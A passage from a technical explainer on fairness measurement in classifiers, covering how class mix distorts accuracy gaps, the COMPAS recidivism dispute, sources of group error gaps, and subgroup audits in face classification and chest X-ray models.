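Even with correct labels and complete coverage, an accuracy gap can be hard to interpret. Accuracy is the average of the recalls weighted by the class mix, so it can differ between groups even when the recalls do not. For any number of classes:

accuracy of a group = sum over classes of (share of the group in the class × recall for the class)

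Each product is the share of the group that belongs to a class and is predicted correctly, so the products add up to the group's accuracy.

Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of positives and 95% of negatives in both of two groups, so that equalized odds holds. Half of group 1 is positive, but only a tenth of group 2. The accuracies are:

- Group 1: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 77.5%
- Group 2: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 91.5%

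The accuracy gap is 14 points, even though members of the positive class are equally likely to be classified correctly in both groups, as are members of the negative class. Group 2 has higher accuracy only because a larger share of its members belong to the class that the classifier predicts correctly more often.

### Separating class mix from recall

A difference in how common each class is in the two groups can reverse a comparison of their accuracy. In this invented example with three classes, the classifier does better for group B in every class, yet its overall accuracy is 15 points lower for B than for A.

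| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, class mix** | 80% | 10% | 10% | |
| **Group A, recall** | 90% | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| **Group B, class mix** | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| **Group B, recall** | 95% | 60% | 60% | 67% |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of group A is in the easy class and most of group B is in the two hard classes.

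To remove the effect, we can calculate what the accuracies would be if both groups had the same class mix. With A's mix, group B would score 88%, which is 6 points more than A. With B's mix, group A would score 58%, which is 9 points less than B. The average of the two comparisons puts B's advantage in recall at 7.5 points. Class mix must then account for 22.5 points in A's favour, since 22.5 − 7.5 = 15. The general formulas are:

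- class-mix part = sum over classes of (difference in shares × average of the two recalls)
- recall part = sum over classes of (average of the two shares × difference in recalls)

Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

The recall part is relevant to whether the classifier works equally well for similar people in different groups. But the class-mix part also reflects real errors. A third of group B gets a wrong answer, and a clinic that serves mainly group B will have to deal with those errors whatever their cause.

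A simpler way to remove the effect of class mix is to compare balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the recalls. It equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common. Balanced accuracy is 63.3% for group A and 71.7% for group B, so it ranks them correctly. In the earlier two-class example, it is 77.5% for both groups. However, a rare class counts as much as a common one, so a recall estimated from a handful of people can change the result a lot. Opposite differences in recall can still cancel out. In the age-band example, balanced accuracy is 76.7% for one group and 78.9% for the other, although the program recognises 90% of the youngest people in the first group and 70% in the second.

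### When equal accuracy and equalized odds hold together

With two classes, a short calculation shows when a classifier can satisfy both requirements. Let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates of the two groups. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same recall for positives, r₊, and the same recall for negatives, r₋. The accuracy of group 1 is p₁r₊ + (1 − p₁)r₋, and the formula for group 2 is the same with p₂. Subtracting one from the other gives:

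accuracy gap = (p₁ − p₂) × (r₊ − r₋)

The gap is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. So if the base rates differ, the groups have equal accuracy only if the classifier correctly identifies the same fraction of positives as of negatives. Conversely, if both recalls equal r, accuracy is r in every group, whatever the base rate.

Both a perfect classifier and a coin toss meet this condition. A developer may be able to meet it by adjusting the thresholds, but the resulting classifier is often unsuitable for the task. For example, a screening test for a dangerous disease should usually have a lower false negative rate than false positive rate.

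With more than two classes, the recalls need not all be equal. Under equalized odds, accuracy parity holds if and only if:

sum over classes of (difference in shares × common recall) = 0

Suppose the recalls for three classes are 90%, 80% and 70% in both groups, and the class mixes are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The second group has a smaller share of people in both the easiest and the hardest class, and these differences offset each other, so accuracy is 83% in each group. Equal accuracy despite different class mixes becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. If a third group has the same recalls and the same accuracy, the three recalls must equal one another unless the three class mixes lie on a straight line.

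### Equal predictive values and equal selection rates

Precision gives a matching result. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that there are two ways to calculate how many people in a group have a given true class and a given prediction. One starts with the true classes and asks how the classifier labels their members. The other starts with the predictions and asks how many of them are right. Applied to the correct predictions, the second way gives:

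accuracy of a group = sum over classes of (share predicted to be in the class × precision for the class)

If there are two classes and each class's precision is the same in both groups, the accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share predicted positive, multiplied by the difference between the two precisions. When the base rates differ, the shares predicted positive must also differ, because those shares and the precisions determine the base rate. Accuracy can then be equal only if the two precisions are equal. With more classes, accuracy is equal only if the products of each class's precision and the difference between the groups in its predicted share add up to zero.

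Predictive parity in its usual sense is easier to combine with equal accuracy, because it covers only the precision of positive predictions. This invented example satisfies both:

| | True positives | Missed positives | False alarms | True negatives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Group 2** | 200 | 150 | 50 | 600 | 80% | 80% | 57% |

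If the positives are people who need treatment, the classifier misses a fifth of them in group 1 and more than two fifths in group 2. An auditor who checked only accuracy and precision would not detect this difference.

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. A classifier that is always right violates it whenever the proportions of the classes differ between groups, so groups can have exactly equal accuracy and very unequal selection rates.

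Demographic parity does not guarantee equal accuracy either, even when equalized odds also holds. *Classification* proves that, with two classes and unequal base rates, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the predictions are unrelated to the truth. With more classes, Grazioso and colleagues show that a useful classifier can satisfy both in rare cases. Suppose class 1 makes up 40% of each group, and the classifier recognises 80% of its members. It cannot tell classes 2 and 3 apart, so it labels 60% of the members of each "class 2" and 30% "class 3". If group A has 50% of its people in class 2 and 10% in class 3, and group B has the reverse, both criteria hold exactly. But accuracy is 65% for A and 53% for B, because the classifier labels people in these two classes "class 2" more often than "class 3", and "class 2" is correct more often in A.

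### Opposite errors in the COMPAS risk scores

The best-known example of similar accuracy with very different errors is COMPAS, a commercial tool developed in the 1990s that scores defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

In 2016, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest as proof that the person had done so. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, give these figures:

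| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffended (base rate)** | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **Scored medium or high** | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| **Accuracy** | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Precision of medium or high scores** | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| **Precision of low scores** | 65.0% | 71.2% |

The accuracy gap is 3.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.4. The gaps in the two error rates are about 20 points each, in opposite directions. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

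The differences in error rates mostly cancel in the accuracy gap. COMPAS correctly classifies a larger share of white defendants among those who did not reoffend, which adds 11.7 percentage points to the gap, and a larger share of Black defendants among those who did, which removes 9.0. The difference in base rates adds less than half a point. Balanced accuracy is also similar for the two groups, at 63.6% for Black defendants and 64.4% for white defendants, so it does not reveal the differences in error rates.

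The two differences cancel in the accuracy figure, but both harm Black defendants if a court gives a harsher penalty to everyone whom a tool labels high risk, because a wrong low score benefits a defendant and a wrong high score does not. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated the size of this effect. If a medium or high COMPAS score added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Among defendants who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.0 months more. If a high score instead brings extra support, as some tools' designers intend, the differences benefit Black defendants.

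People predicting without COMPAS made similar errors. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 online participants to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict who would reoffend. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reported that both the participants and COMPAS had false positive rates close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white ones. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. The unequal errors therefore probably do not come from anything peculiar to the COMPAS formula.

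Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and objected to the study. Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. That objection weakens the contrast between a complex tool and a simple one, but it does not affect the error rates.

### What each side claimed

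ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion, relying largely on predictive parity. A medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, though slightly more so for Black defendants.

Both sides also used the word "accuracy" for other quantities. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending at roughly the same rate for white (59%) and Black (63%) defendants, but those figures are precisions. It also reported a "predictive accuracy" of 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants, which measures how often the scores rank two defendants in the right order of risk. Northpointe based its claim of "accuracy equity" on a similar measure of ranking. Compared with white defendants, Black defendants therefore had higher precision, about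 the same ranking accuracy and a lower share of correct predictions.

Northpointe also accused the journalists of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score even after ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This reply is relevant because it compares people with similar records and outcomes. But ProPublica also calculated that a medium or high score raises the odds of reoffending by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and wrongly inferred that a white defendant with such a score is more likely to reoffend than a Black one. Black defendants started from a higher base rate, and ProPublica's own table shows that a larger share of them reoffended after getting such a score (63%, against 59% of white defendants).

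*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in handling screening dates left too many reoffenders in the dataset, 45.1% of all defendants instead of 36.2%. It also found that this distorts the predictive values but has little effect on accuracy or the error rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS correctly identified 63% of those who reoffended and 68% of those who did not. Accuracy is the average of these two rates weighted by each group's share of defendants, and because the rates are similar, correcting the base rate changes accuracy by less than half a point. The same correction lowers the precision of medium and high scores from 61% to about 52%.

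### Which criteria can hold together

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings are connected. In any group with base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and precision (PPV) satisfy:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ. For example, suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, roughly those of the Black and white defendants. If both groups have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, their false positive rates must be 45% and 28%. Accuracy is then 60% in the first group and 69% in the second, so equal precision and recall do not guarantee equal accuracy.

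The result means that Northpointe could not have equalised both error rates while keeping exact predictive parity unless its predictions were perfect. It does not settle which criterion the company should have given up. *Classification* notes that ordinary training often makes scores about equally reliable across groups. Predictive parity is therefore weak evidence that a developer has done anything about fairness.

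Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for risk scores, without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same probability in every group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in every group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

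Neither theorem includes equal accuracy. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, systematically searched combinations of seven criteria, including equal accuracy, for two classes and two groups. They called a combination possible if it allowed a range of base rates and confusion matrices. By that definition, any two of the criteria can hold together, but only five of the 35 combinations of three can, and no combination of four can. Equal accuracy is part of two of the five possible combinations of three.

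The five combinations are "possible" only in a limited sense, because each either imposes a strong condition or contains a redundant criterion. Treatment equality, one of the criteria, requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group. The right-hand column follows from the formulas above and assumes unequal base rates.

| Criteria that can hold together | What the combination involves |
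|---|---|
| **Equal true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy** | The classifier must recognise positives and negatives equally often |
| **Equal precision for positive predictions, equal precision for negative predictions, equal accuracy** | Positive and negative predictions must be equally reliable |
| **Demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates** | The predictions must be unrelated to the true class |
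| **Equal true positive rates, equal precision for positive predictions, treatment equality** | The third criterion follows from the other two |
| **Equal false positive rates, equal precision for negative predictions, treatment equality** | The third criterion follows from the other two |

Defrance and De Bie wanted to exclude combinations that make a classifier useless, but the third row passes their test because a classifier that guesses at random can still label any share of people positive. They also checked only whether the numbers in the confusion matrices are consistent, so a developer may not be able to build a classifier that produces them from the available data.

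### How much the measures disagree in practice

Real classifiers rarely satisfy any criterion exactly, so auditors also need to know whether different measures lead to the same conclusion. In Grazioso and colleagues' three-class test on the Adult census data, the accuracy gap between the sexes was 3.7 points and the largest gap in precision was 6.5. The equalized odds gap was 33.4 points, and the demographic parity gap was 32.3. With a tolerance of 5 points, the classifier would meet the accuracy criterion and fail the other three.

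In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure such disagreement with a single number. He tested two face-matching models on Labeled Faces in the Wild and calculated accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates for four groups. His Fairness Disagreement Index combines how much the measures' rescaled values differ with how differently the measures rank the groups. Zero means perfect agreement. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

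These results are weak evidence. The dataset has no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, and differences between such groups are a poor measure of demographic bias. His results table also gives one group a false positive rate of 5%, a false negative rate of 3% and an accuracy of 90%, which are inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls for the two classes, here 95% and 97%, so it has to lie between them.

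The index may exaggerate disagreement. High accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, but the published formula includes no step for reversing one before the comparison. In Alsayed's table, all three measures rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The formula as written gives 0.91 for that table, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted into an error rate.

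## Why accuracy differs between groups

A classifier can be less accurate for one group because the developer had too few training examples from the group, or because the inputs predict that group's outcomes less well than other people's. Collecting more examples from the group will narrow the gap in the first case but do little in the second.

### A gap that the best possible classifier would have

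Suppose a bank predicts which applicants will repay a loan. For applicants with a long credit history, the best possible prediction is right 90% of the time. For those with a short history, it is right 60% of the time. In group A, 80% of applicants have a long history, and in group B only 20% do. The accuracies are:

- Group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
- Group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Accuracy differs by 18 points between the groups, although the classifier is equally accurate for applicants with the same kind of history, regardless of group.

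Accuracy can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Suppose half of the applicants with long histories have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance, while for applicants with short histories the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of each group then repays. Recall for both classes is 84% in group A and 66% in group B, so balanced accuracy also differs by 18 points, and the classifier violates equalized odds.

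Group B's 34% error rate is irreducible, meaning that even the best possible classifier would have it, because the inputs do not determine the answer. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) points out that the classifier with the lowest possible error overall also has the lowest possible error for each group, provided it may use group membership. The bank therefore cannot raise group B's accuracy with the inputs it has, and could equalise the two groups only by making worse predictions for group A. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that, for any task and any measure of error, if all groups have the same error rate, that rate must be at least as high as the highest irreducible error among them.

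However, irreducible error depends on the inputs. If the bank also collected rent payment records, it might predict repayment much better for applicants with short credit histories.

### Noise, bias and variance

Real classifiers are not the best possible, so their gaps usually have other causes too. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated these causes by adapting a standard decomposition of prediction error. They imagined a developer who trains the same algorithm many times, each time on a new random training set of the same size. For any one case, they defined:

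- Noise: the chance that the best possible prediction is wrong.
- Bias: 1 if the algorithm's usual prediction, the one it makes after most of the training runs, differs from the best possible prediction, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance: the share of training runs after which the algorithm departs from its usual prediction.

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain medical record survive. The best prediction is "survives", and the noise is 20%. If the algorithm predicts "survives" after 90% of training runs, its bias is 0 and its variance is 10%. The chance of an error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%.

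That is less than the 30% we get by adding noise and variance, because an unusual prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues' formula allows for this by reducing the noise term, here from 20% to 16%. It also subtracts variance where the usual prediction is not the best one, since departing from it then helps. With these adjustments, the parts add up exactly for each group, and so do the differences between groups:

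accuracy gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The differences can have opposite signs, so a small gap may conceal two large problems. Each part has its own remedy.

| Part | Usual reason for a difference between groups | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance** | Too few training examples from one group, or more varied cases in it | More examples |
| **Bias** | A model too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
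| **Noise** | Inputs that are less informative about one group | Additional or better measurements |

Morgenstern and Roth describe how bias can arise in university admissions. Taking advanced science courses is a sign of talent at well-funded schools, but not taking them is no evidence of a lack of talent at poor schools that don't offer them. A single model for all applicants will mostly fit the larger group, and if that group went to well-funded schools, the model will penalise everyone else for not taking courses that were unavailable to them. In the extreme case, a feature that indicates success in two thirds of the population indicates failure in the other third. The best rule that ignores group membership then classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. A rule that uses group membership makes no errors, but the law often forbids using group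 membership in lending and insurance.

Training a separate model for each group also removes this kind of bias, but it can raise variance. When Chen and colleagues tried it, error rates rose for both groups because each model had fewer training examples.

Variance can differ even between groups of equal size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a single model for two groups and shows that the same estimation error can reduce accuracy more for one group than for the other, because their members have different features. A developer can measure variance by retraining the model on resampled data and counting how often each group's predictions change.

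Than also argues that limited training data must cause disparities even without noise. But the theorem offered as proof shows only that, for the least favourable data, the expected ratio of the two groups' error rates is at least 1/4. This bound allows equal error rates, which have a ratio of 1.

Simple equipment can sometimes reduce measurement noise. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that false matches were more common when the skin in both photographs was very dark or very bright. The images of African Americans were darker on average than those of white people. The paper suggests adjusting the lighting for each photograph so that the skin's brightness falls within a target range.

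### What more data would change

Chen and colleagues applied the decomposition to 32,561 records from the Adult census data. They trained a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. The error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a margin of error of 6.9 points.

They then varied the number of training examples, n, and fitted a curve to the error rates:

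error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the training set size, n, grows. The constant δ is the noise and any lasting bias that would remain with unlimited data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The table compares the gaps after training on most of the dataset with the gaps the researchers estimated for unlimited data.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Estimated gap with unlimited data |
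|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False negative rate** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | about 4 points |
| **False positive rate** | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | about 8 points |

More data of the same kind would therefore reduce the difference in missed high earners by about a third but would not change the difference in false alarms.

Noise probably accounts for much of the rest. One method, which checks how often very similar people have different incomes, gives an irreducible error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. This fits the earlier finding that women's incomes are easier to predict in these data. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because another method in the same paper gives at most 4% for men, which contradicts the first method's minimum of 10%.

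To decide which new inputs to collect, Chen and colleagues looked for kinds of people among whom the gap in error rates between women and men was unusually large. Among high earners in executive and managerial jobs, the random forest missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. The researchers suggested that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help.

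Their other experiments suggested different explanations. In predictions of star ratings from book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by women could close the gap between male and female authors entirely. In predictions of death among 25,879 intensive-care patients, group size was a poor predictor of error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so the researchers proposed collecting more examples or more detailed information about those patients.

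The decomposition is hardest to use where noise matters most, because measuring noise requires knowing the best possible classifier, which nobody can observe. Chen and colleagues noted that no method of estimating noise is reliable without assumptions about the data. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to address this problem for two-class tasks. The method needs no input features, only each person's group and a "soft label", the probability that the person belongs to the positive class. A hospital might estimate this probability by asking several doctors to assess a patient and taking the share who diagnose the disease. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of these probabilities.

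### Causal diagrams and weighted comparisons

In the loan example, the difference in credit histories explains the whole gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, examines when evaluators can expect this kind of explanation to hold. The researchers drew causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some tasks the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, while in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The diagrams link group membership to the features or the outcome through unmeasured factors that differ between groups, such as living conditions, rather than treating membership itself as a cause.

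The table lists the four basic diagrams and what each guarantees for the best possible model. "Reliable scores" means that people with the same score have the same chance of being positive in every group. This is sufficiency applied to scores instead of final predictions.

| Diagram | How the groups differ | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | They have different features, but the same features imply the same risk | Reliable scores | Reliable scores |
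| **Outcome shift** | The same features imply different risks | No guarantee | Reliable scores |
| **Label shift** | The condition is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | Equal recall for each class | Reliable scores |
| **Presentation shift** | The condition is equally common, but looks different | No guarantee | Reliable scores |

When both differences occur together in the same causal direction, the guarantees are the same as under outcome shift. No diagram guarantees equal accuracy, even with unlimited, representative data. Only label shift guarantees equal recall, and it does so for any model that ignores group membership, even a poor one. So if a doctor has good reason to think a disease produces the same symptoms in two groups, unequal recall is a warning sign, but unequal accuracy may not be.

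Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual comparison of accuracy between groups with a weighted one. The evaluator chooses a factor that might explain the gap, such as credit history, and weights each person in the test set by the probability that someone with the same credit history belongs to the group in question. The weighted test set then resembles the group in credit history, and the evaluator compares the classifier's accuracy on it with the classifier's accuracy on the group.

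In the loan example with equally large groups, group B contains 20% of the applicants with long credit histories and 80% of those with short ones. Half of all applicants have a long history and half a short one, so the weighted accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. Group B's own accuracy is also 66%, so credit history explains its shortfall.

This comparison also tests conditional independence, meaning whether group membership still matters once the evaluator knows the chosen factor. If the factor is the full set of features and the model does not use group membership, a clear difference means people with the same features have different risks in different groups. If the factor is the model's score, a clear difference means the scores are not equally reliable across groups.

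To check the theory, the researchers simulated each diagram with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases, and the results generally matched the table. They also used census survey records from California to predict, for six racial and ethnic groups, whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Covariate shift was a roughly correct assumption for income, since the features explained much of the difference between groups and adding group membership as an input improved predictions only a little. It was wrong for insurance, where the features generally did not explain the differences and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group.

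The weighted comparison cannot distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by poor training. Suppose the bank could have reached 85% accuracy for people with short credit histories but had few of them in its training data. The weighted accuracy would still be 66%, and credit history would still seem to explain the gap. The method is also uninformative when the features almost identify a person's group, because weighting then mostly compares the group with itself.

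### Selection bias

All these comparisons assume that the test data represent the people on whom the system will be used. Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to appear in the data. Pfohl and colleagues found that the best model with access to group membership still gives correct risks if selection depends only on features or group. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong but remain equally reliable across groups. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the errors can differ between groups in ways that cannot be detected from the data.

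This example uses selection rates from one of the paper's simulations. A hospital asks patients a year after treatment whether they have relapsed. In both groups, 80% of those who have not relapsed reply. Among those who have relapsed, 50% reply in group 1 and only 25% in group 2. As a result, among patients with a true relapse risk of 70%, 59% of those who reply in group 1 have relapsed, compared with 42% in group 2. A model trained on the replies, with group membership as an input, will predict a relapse for these patients in group 1 and no relapse in group 2.

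| | Accuracy among patients who replied | Accuracy among all patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 59% | 70% |
| **Group 2** | 58% | 30% |

The hospital would measure a gap of about 1 point when the true gap is 40. To correct this error, it would need to trace some patients who did not reply, or know how the chance of replying depends on relapse in each group. Testing more of the patients who replied would not correct it.

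### Skin colour, hair and the training-data explanation

The usual explanation for the results of the Gender Shades audit is that the companies trained their software on too few images of dark-skinned women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* still gave imbalanced training data as a cause in 2026. Irreducible error cannot account for much of the gap, because Microsoft's 2018 version classified nearly all of the same portraits correctly. But the audit compared groups that differed in many ways, so it could not show which difference caused the errors.

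Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, investigated why accuracy differs between groups by changing one feature at a time. The team, mostly from IBM Research, assembled 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and tested IBM's service. It classified gender correctly for 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of each other group.

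They first lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women and left the rest of each picture unchanged. The simpler method shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount. The other, which looked more realistic, matched the range of brightness to that of a lighter face. Most scores hardly changed. Lightening corrected the service's classification of five women with the simpler method and nine with the realistic one. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the simpler method and two with the realistic one.

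The researchers concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect. That is slightly too strong, since nine women are about a quarter of those the service had misclassified, but most of the errors did not depend on skin colour.

Hair seemed a likelier cause, because 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair.

| | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
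| **Dark-skinned women** | 75% correct | 92% correct | 72% |
| **Light-skinned women** | 90% correct | 99.5% correct | 46% |

Yet the classifiers were less accurate for dark-skinned women at either hair length. If we separate the effects as we did for class mix and recall, the difference in hair length accounts for only about 3 of the roughly 15 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. The gap also persisted when the team cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers for the cropped pictures. One of these was right for 66% of dark-skinned women and 81% of light-skinned women.

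The team then searched for the parts of a face that were enough for a classifier to label it "female", and found lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suspected that the classifier had learned a narrow range of female appearances from training on photographs of celebrities. This is the weakest part of the study, because the search used a different and less accurate classifier than IBM's service, and it identified what led to the label "female" rather than what caused the errors.

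Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used artificial faces instead. The team, which included Amazon researchers, generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. The faces in each set varied in skin tone (light or dark), hair length (short or longer) and apparent gender (male or female). Five annotators rated each attribute of every picture, and their judgments served as the true labels. The researchers then removed pictures that showed children or looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,335 faces.

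Researchers trained two gender classifiers, one on celebrity photographs and one on FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. On real portraits of members of parliament, both did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, as commercial systems had. On matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. Error rates were higher for women with short hair than for women with longer hair, and age, facial hair and make-up also affected accuracy. The researchers concluded that the portraits had made errors related to hair length look like errors caused by skin tone, because few of the light-skinned women in them had short hair.

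The two studies' findings agree on skin colour but not on hair. One reason may be that they tested different classifiers. A classifier may rely on hair if the image includes it, but must use other cues if the face is cropped. Another reason is that the generator was trained mainly on pictures of white people. When it darkened a face, it kept the other features the same, so the test could not detect a weakness on facial features that are more common among women of African descent. It also tended to add earrings to dark-skinned women, which may have helped the classifiers recognise them.

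Artificial faces can mislead in other ways. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), a test of software that rates how appealing images are, found that skin tone had a large effect on the ratings of generated faces. On real photographs, one measure of the effect was small and had the opposite sign, and another was close to zero. Muthukumar and colleagues' edited photographs of real people are therefore better evidence that skin colour matters little in gender classification.

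The software did misclassify dark-skinned women far more often, whatever the reason, and neither study shows otherwise. Training data may still explain the gap, but both studies change which images a developer should add. Muthukumar and colleagues called for training images that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers. The failure of the classifier trained on FairFace also suggests that balancing a dataset by race and gender is not enough.

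Neither team retrained a classifier with the images it recommended. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes a way to test whether a shortage of examples from one group causes the accuracy gap. The developer continues training a model on several datasets in which that group's share ranges from 0% to 100%. If the model does as well on the group at 0% as at 100%, the shortage is not the cause. A developer could run this test separately for dark-skinned women with short hair and with long hair.

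## Accuracy by group in medical imaging, age estimation and language models

In a test of gender classification, women and men are about equally common, so accuracy reflects how well the software does on both. In medical imaging, most patients do not have the disease a program looks for, so accuracy mostly reflects how well it does on patients without it. Age checks and chatbot answers raise other difficulties, because someone has to set the boundaries between age classes or decide what counts as a correct answer.

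### Chest X-rays and missed disease

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and tested it on another 22,281 images. It classified 87% of the test images correctly, but its sensitivity (recall of the positive class) was only 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Its specificity (recall of the negative class) was 94%.

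These rates imply that about 15% of the images were labeled "cardiomegaly". A program that classified every heart as normal would therefore have been about 85% accurate, almost as accurate as the trained model.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 13,134 | 88% | 48% | 94% |
| **Women** | 9,127 | 87% | 46% | 93% |
| **Aged up to 60** | 10,032 | 91% | 51% | 95% |
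| **Aged over 60** | 12,229 | 84% | 45% | 92% |
| **White** | 12,635 | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| **Asian** | 2,418 | 86% | 48% | 93% |
| **Black** | 1,164 | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Of the groups in the table, the model was least accurate for Black patients but had the highest sensitivity for them, detecting 60% of their enlarged hearts compared with 43% among white patients. Its accuracy was lower partly because it raised more false alarms, flagging 11% of Black patients with normal hearts and 6% of white patients with normal hearts. Enlarged hearts were also more common among Black patients (about 21% of images compared with 14% for white patients, judging from the published rates), and the model is less accurate for patients with the condition than for those without it. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model served Black patients worst, even though it was most likely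 to detect the condition in those who had it.

The 7-point gap between the age groups is also hard to interpret, because the condition was roughly twice as common in the older group. A program that classified every heart as normal would have had an accuracy gap of about 8 points.

Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the model's worst failures might not correspond to demographic groups. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups of similar images, based on a general-purpose image model's description of each image and on the cardiomegaly model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups. The groups differed most clearly in how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, and some contained many patients with tubes or other devices. The next table converts the published rates for groups A14 and A5 into approximate counts per 1,000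 images.

| Per 1,000 images | A14 | A5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enlarged hearts** | 84 | 610 |
| **Detected** | 13 | 600 |
| **Missed** | 71 | 10 |
| **Normal hearts** | 916 | 390 |
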